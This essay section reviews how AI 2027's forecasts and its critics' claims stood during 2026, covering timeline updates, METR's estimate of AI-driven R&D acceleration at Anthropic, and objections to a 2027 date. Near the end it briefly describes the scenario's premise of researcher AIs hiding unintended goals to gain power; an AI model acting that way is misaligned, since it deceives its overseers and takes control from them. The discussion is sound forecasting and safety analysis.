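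## Shorter dates again in 2026 and how the critics' claims stand

The later dates that newspapers reported in January 2026 did not last long. On 2 April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, to mid-2030. By November the AI Futures Project expected a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, to arrive in 2027.

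### The April and August updates

The April revision came partly from new measurements and partly from a change in Kokotajlo's opinion about what an Automated Coder would need. METR's updated time-horizon measurements showed a faster trend, and newly tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept to it. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, this lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

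Kokotajlo and colleagues also pointed to sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying, in public and in private, that automated research was close.

In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of AI progress from 65% to about 75% of the pace in AI 2027, and in August the team widened the estimate to 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

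The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* of 16 August said that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs and people disagree about how sharply the trend should bend. Fourteen months earlier, titotal had made much the same complaint about the bend. The update added two other methods, one using AI companies' revenue and one using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies.

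An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the uplift method tracks the part above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The starting value is hard to estimate. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in an internal survey. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives a date in spring 2029 and starting from 4 gives September 2027. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about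 risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. These were the August forecasts for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
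| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median was now in 2027, the year in AI 2027's title, while Lifland still thought there was a one-in-ten chance of waiting until the 2070s or longer. The team also clarified that its forecasts assume AI companies go as fast as technically feasible. The team had implied in earlier documents that the dates allowed for slowdowns by governments and others, but some of the forecasters had not been allowing for them.

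### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence that upset these forecasts came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

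The published part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica notes that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

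METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. People were still essential, since AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR says most of the evidence it found most informative was redacted to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment, most of all for the 80% figure. METR took no payment for the work and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

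The same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had in July. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### From a doubled pace to 2027

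Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's numbers to make a forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

They first calculated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical pace. This is roughly the result if progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of that doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. They then compared this with AI 2027 and found that the real speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, uplift had received the scenario's worst grade.

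A speedup of 1.7 is small beside the scenario's later figures, but it implies that AI is helping individual researchers by a much larger factor. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better software and more training compute, and only software has sped up. If each normally supplies half of the progress, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, research speed grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it through labor alone takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's own range is four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises the figure to about ten. In informal polls,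 Anthropic's staff had put it at about twelve.

Lifland and colleagues extended these trends in several ways to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
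| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain a takeoff | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

Everyone who wrote the post concluded that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would follow before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

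The problem with the February date in the last row of the table is that it comes from unlikely runs of the model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. To get the February date, the team discarded the runs in which this did not happen and looked at what the remaining ones did next. The model had just failed a three-month forecast, and the team could not say with confidence why.

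The August model's 4% forecast is also a reason to doubt METR's measurement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that METR's findings were ten times as likely if the true speedup was at least 1.7 as if it was lower. Someone who trusted the model would still put the chance of so large a speedup at only about 29%. The team mostly trusted METR over its own model. That may well have been right, since METR had seen the inside of the company, but it means the model contributed little to the most dramatic revision the team has published.

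### Objections to the November forecast

The authors wrote the post quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that it might contain modeling errors, which they thought unlikely to change the main conclusions. The wide range of METR's estimate matters more than these possible errors. By the same rough arithmetic as before, a total acceleration of 1.3 would put AI's part at about 1.2, and an acceleration of 3 would put it at 2.4. The lower result would be close to what skeptical insiders had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

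Tadepalli (2026) made the most detailed reply in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer and then changed his mind. He noted that METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. If the latter had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. He thought Anthropic had almost certainly bought more computing power for experiments, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more to work with. AI is still an indirect cause of the extra spending, but his objection means that researchers need much less direct help from AI than Cotra calculated.

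He also found the reported uplift implausible. He calculated that if AI really made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. His figures fit a rule in which working seven times faster is equivalent to having 49 times as many people. OpenAI had asked its own researchers about a similar choice. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. By the same rule, the newer AI makes them about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. The question leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and the answers come from a different company, but neither difference easily explains the gap between 1.3 and 12.

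Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, also used internal data from other companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared AI 2027's curve with the length of task that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the curve was 111 times too high for OpenAI and 114 times too high for Google. Converting capabilities scores into time horizons gave almost 27 hours for the best AI of September, while the companies' own figures work out at roughly 12 and 9 minutes.

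The forecasters had expected some of this gap, and Lifland had already allowed for METR's tasks being tidier than real work. Naam's finding that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October is more damaging, because a fixed allowance for messiness cannot cover a gap that keeps growing. But his data do not include Anthropic, which METR's estimate is about. Naam called Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

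Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the November update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline. He was also puzzled that METR's report had surprised anyone, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things for months. Other well-known forecasters shortened their dates in the same two weeks, but many of them were reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond it.

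### A plan presented as a scenario

Between the April and August updates, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Unlike AI 2027, it recommends a course of action, including an international agreement on advanced AI.

It would be unfair to call the plan inaccurate if its events do not happen because governments ignored it. The plan fails if governments follow its steps and the steps do not work, or if no government could be expected to take them. The pace multiplier, which the team uses to check AI 2027, is no use for judging the plan.

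Bender charged that AI 2027 was a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers. That describes *AI 2040* well, and its authors would hardly object. But *AI 2040* does not show that the earlier scenario was advocacy in disguise, because people who sincerely expect a disaster usually go on to suggest ways to prevent it. Putting the recommendations in a separate text even makes it easier to read AI 2027 as a forecast.

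However, the team's forecasting has become harder to separate from its politics. The August update was late partly because the team was finishing *AI 2040*. It also changed the model so the team could estimate how limits on computing power would slow AI. In November Lifland and colleagues announced the 2027 date and called for an industry-wide pause in the same post. The record so far does not suggest that the team bends its dates to suit the policy, since it published later dates throughout 2025, when earlier ones would have made a stronger case for it. But now that the team has a plan to promote, it needs outside estimators more than it did in April 2025.

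### How other forecasters did

AI 2027 looks more accurate when compared with other forecasts than when judged against its own schedule. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions from several groups with about 18 months of progress.

| Group | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions | Much too slow |
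| General public | Much too slow |
| AI experts | Too slow, but closer |
| Todd himself | Three formal forecasts within his range, two much too slow |
| AI 2027 | Somewhat too fast overall, and among the most accurate |
| Leaders of AI companies | Slightly too fast |

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027 was too low. It projected annual revenue of $38 billion for its leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters thought the 80% time horizon would reach three hours by the end of the year, and it reached that level in April.

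The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

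Todd has a stake in the result, because critics had accused him of repeating company hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. He does count himself among those who were too slow, but his grade for AI 2027 is not independent, because he takes the 70–90% figure from its authors. Most of his examples are also benchmarks and revenue, which companies work directly to raise. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

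### Claims that events have overtaken

In late 2025, El Louadi listed the observed impact of self-improving AI as "None observed". METR has since reported a milder form, in which AI speeds up the people who improve AI. Nobody has reported the stronger form, in which AI improves itself without people, so a narrow version of his claim still holds. But his supporting argument does not hold, because he inferred a slowdown from shrinking gains on an old test, while by METR's measure capabilities at one leading company were growing nearly twice as fast as before.

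Marcus was wrong about mathematics as well as coding agents. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in the subject. Todd recalls that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself without human help is now harder to defend, but events have not refuted it. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" for important autonomous contributions, which is well short of AI doing the work alone.

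The forecasters have also dropped a claim they once shared with their critics. In the joint article of November 2025, both teams agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the AI 2027 side gave something very similar a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's 2025 forecast favored Basch in his bet with the AI 2027 side, but anyone who now expects AI to replace human researchers in 2027 should be glad to take the other side and bet that AI will write code better than those researchers by the end of 2028.

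### Claims that have held up

titotal's objection to the method has held up best. He said that the evidence could not support a precise date and that people should not plan as if it did. Since then Kokotajlo's median for automated coding has gone from 2028 to late 2029, back to mid-2028 and then to November 2027, on slightly different definitions, and a much more careful model missed badly within three months. The miss was in the direction that many of titotal's readers would not have expected. They often took his critique as a reason to expect AI later, but a bad model can be wrong either way. In August Lifland was still pushing his forecast later than the model's output to allow for unknown mistakes in it, and the next mistake turned out to call for an earlier date.

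Marcus's complaint about missing probabilities also stands, at least for the plot. The team now publishes full distributions for its technical milestones, but its probabilities for plot events have come out only in remarks such as one Lifland made to AXRP in August 2026. He said the team gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular kind of goals that its misaligned AIs end up with. That figure is reasonable for such a specific guess, and it would have been useful to readers on the scenario's front page.

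The slow spread of AI through the economy fits Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. By the end of 2025, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, more than most forecasters had expected but still a small share. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google support Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about mistaking benchmark scores for usefulness. Neither result counts heavily against AI 2027, which places most of the economic upheaval after the takeoff. But the scenario describes turmoil in the market for junior programmers by late 2026, and the lack of a large effect on employment so far gives that little support.

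AI 2027's predictions about China have been less accurate than its predictions about technology. By August 2026 its authors saw no sign that Beijing had merged its AI projects or made a major push for computing power, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concluded that "China Wakes Up" had not yet happened. They did better on the gap between the United States and China, which they had put at about six months and now estimated at four or more. Their largest error was on public opinion, where the poll they had chosen showed no increase in concern about AI. Harms, who expected the public to pay little attention, was closer on that measure than Philip, though the authors think AI has become much more prominent in ways the poll does not capture.

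Hanna's complaint that the scenario leaves out politics is also stronger now. Since August, the team's forecasts have explicitly excluded any deliberate slowdown, so they do not estimate how likely unions, voters or governments are to cause one.

### Claims that no date can settle

If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, AI 2027 will have been right about the year and most of its critics will have been wrong. That would not show that superintelligence comes next. People who expect AI to take decades often argue that after research is automated, AI will still need data from medicine, factories and other places outside the laboratory. Tadepalli points out that METR's report contains no evidence on the step from automated research to superintelligence.

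AI arriving exactly on schedule would not settle the dispute over control either. AI 2027 depends on its researcher AIs having goals that their makers did not intend and hiding them well enough to gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary safeguards can prevent even very capable AI from doing so, and Buterin thinks the rest of the world can defend itself.

A single clear case of superintelligence would refute Bender's prediction that it is "never gonna happen," but no number of years without one could prove her right. Most of her other objections do not concern the future. Readers can already judge whether AI 2027 presents the world from Washington's point of view and whether companies should be trying to build superintelligence in the first place, and their answers need not change in 2028.

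The forecast may become impossible to grade. It describes what will happen if companies go as fast as they can, and Lifland and colleagues are asking them not to. If the companies agree to a long pause and 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the missed date will not show whether the pause worked, as the authors could argue, or whether nothing was coming, as skeptics could.
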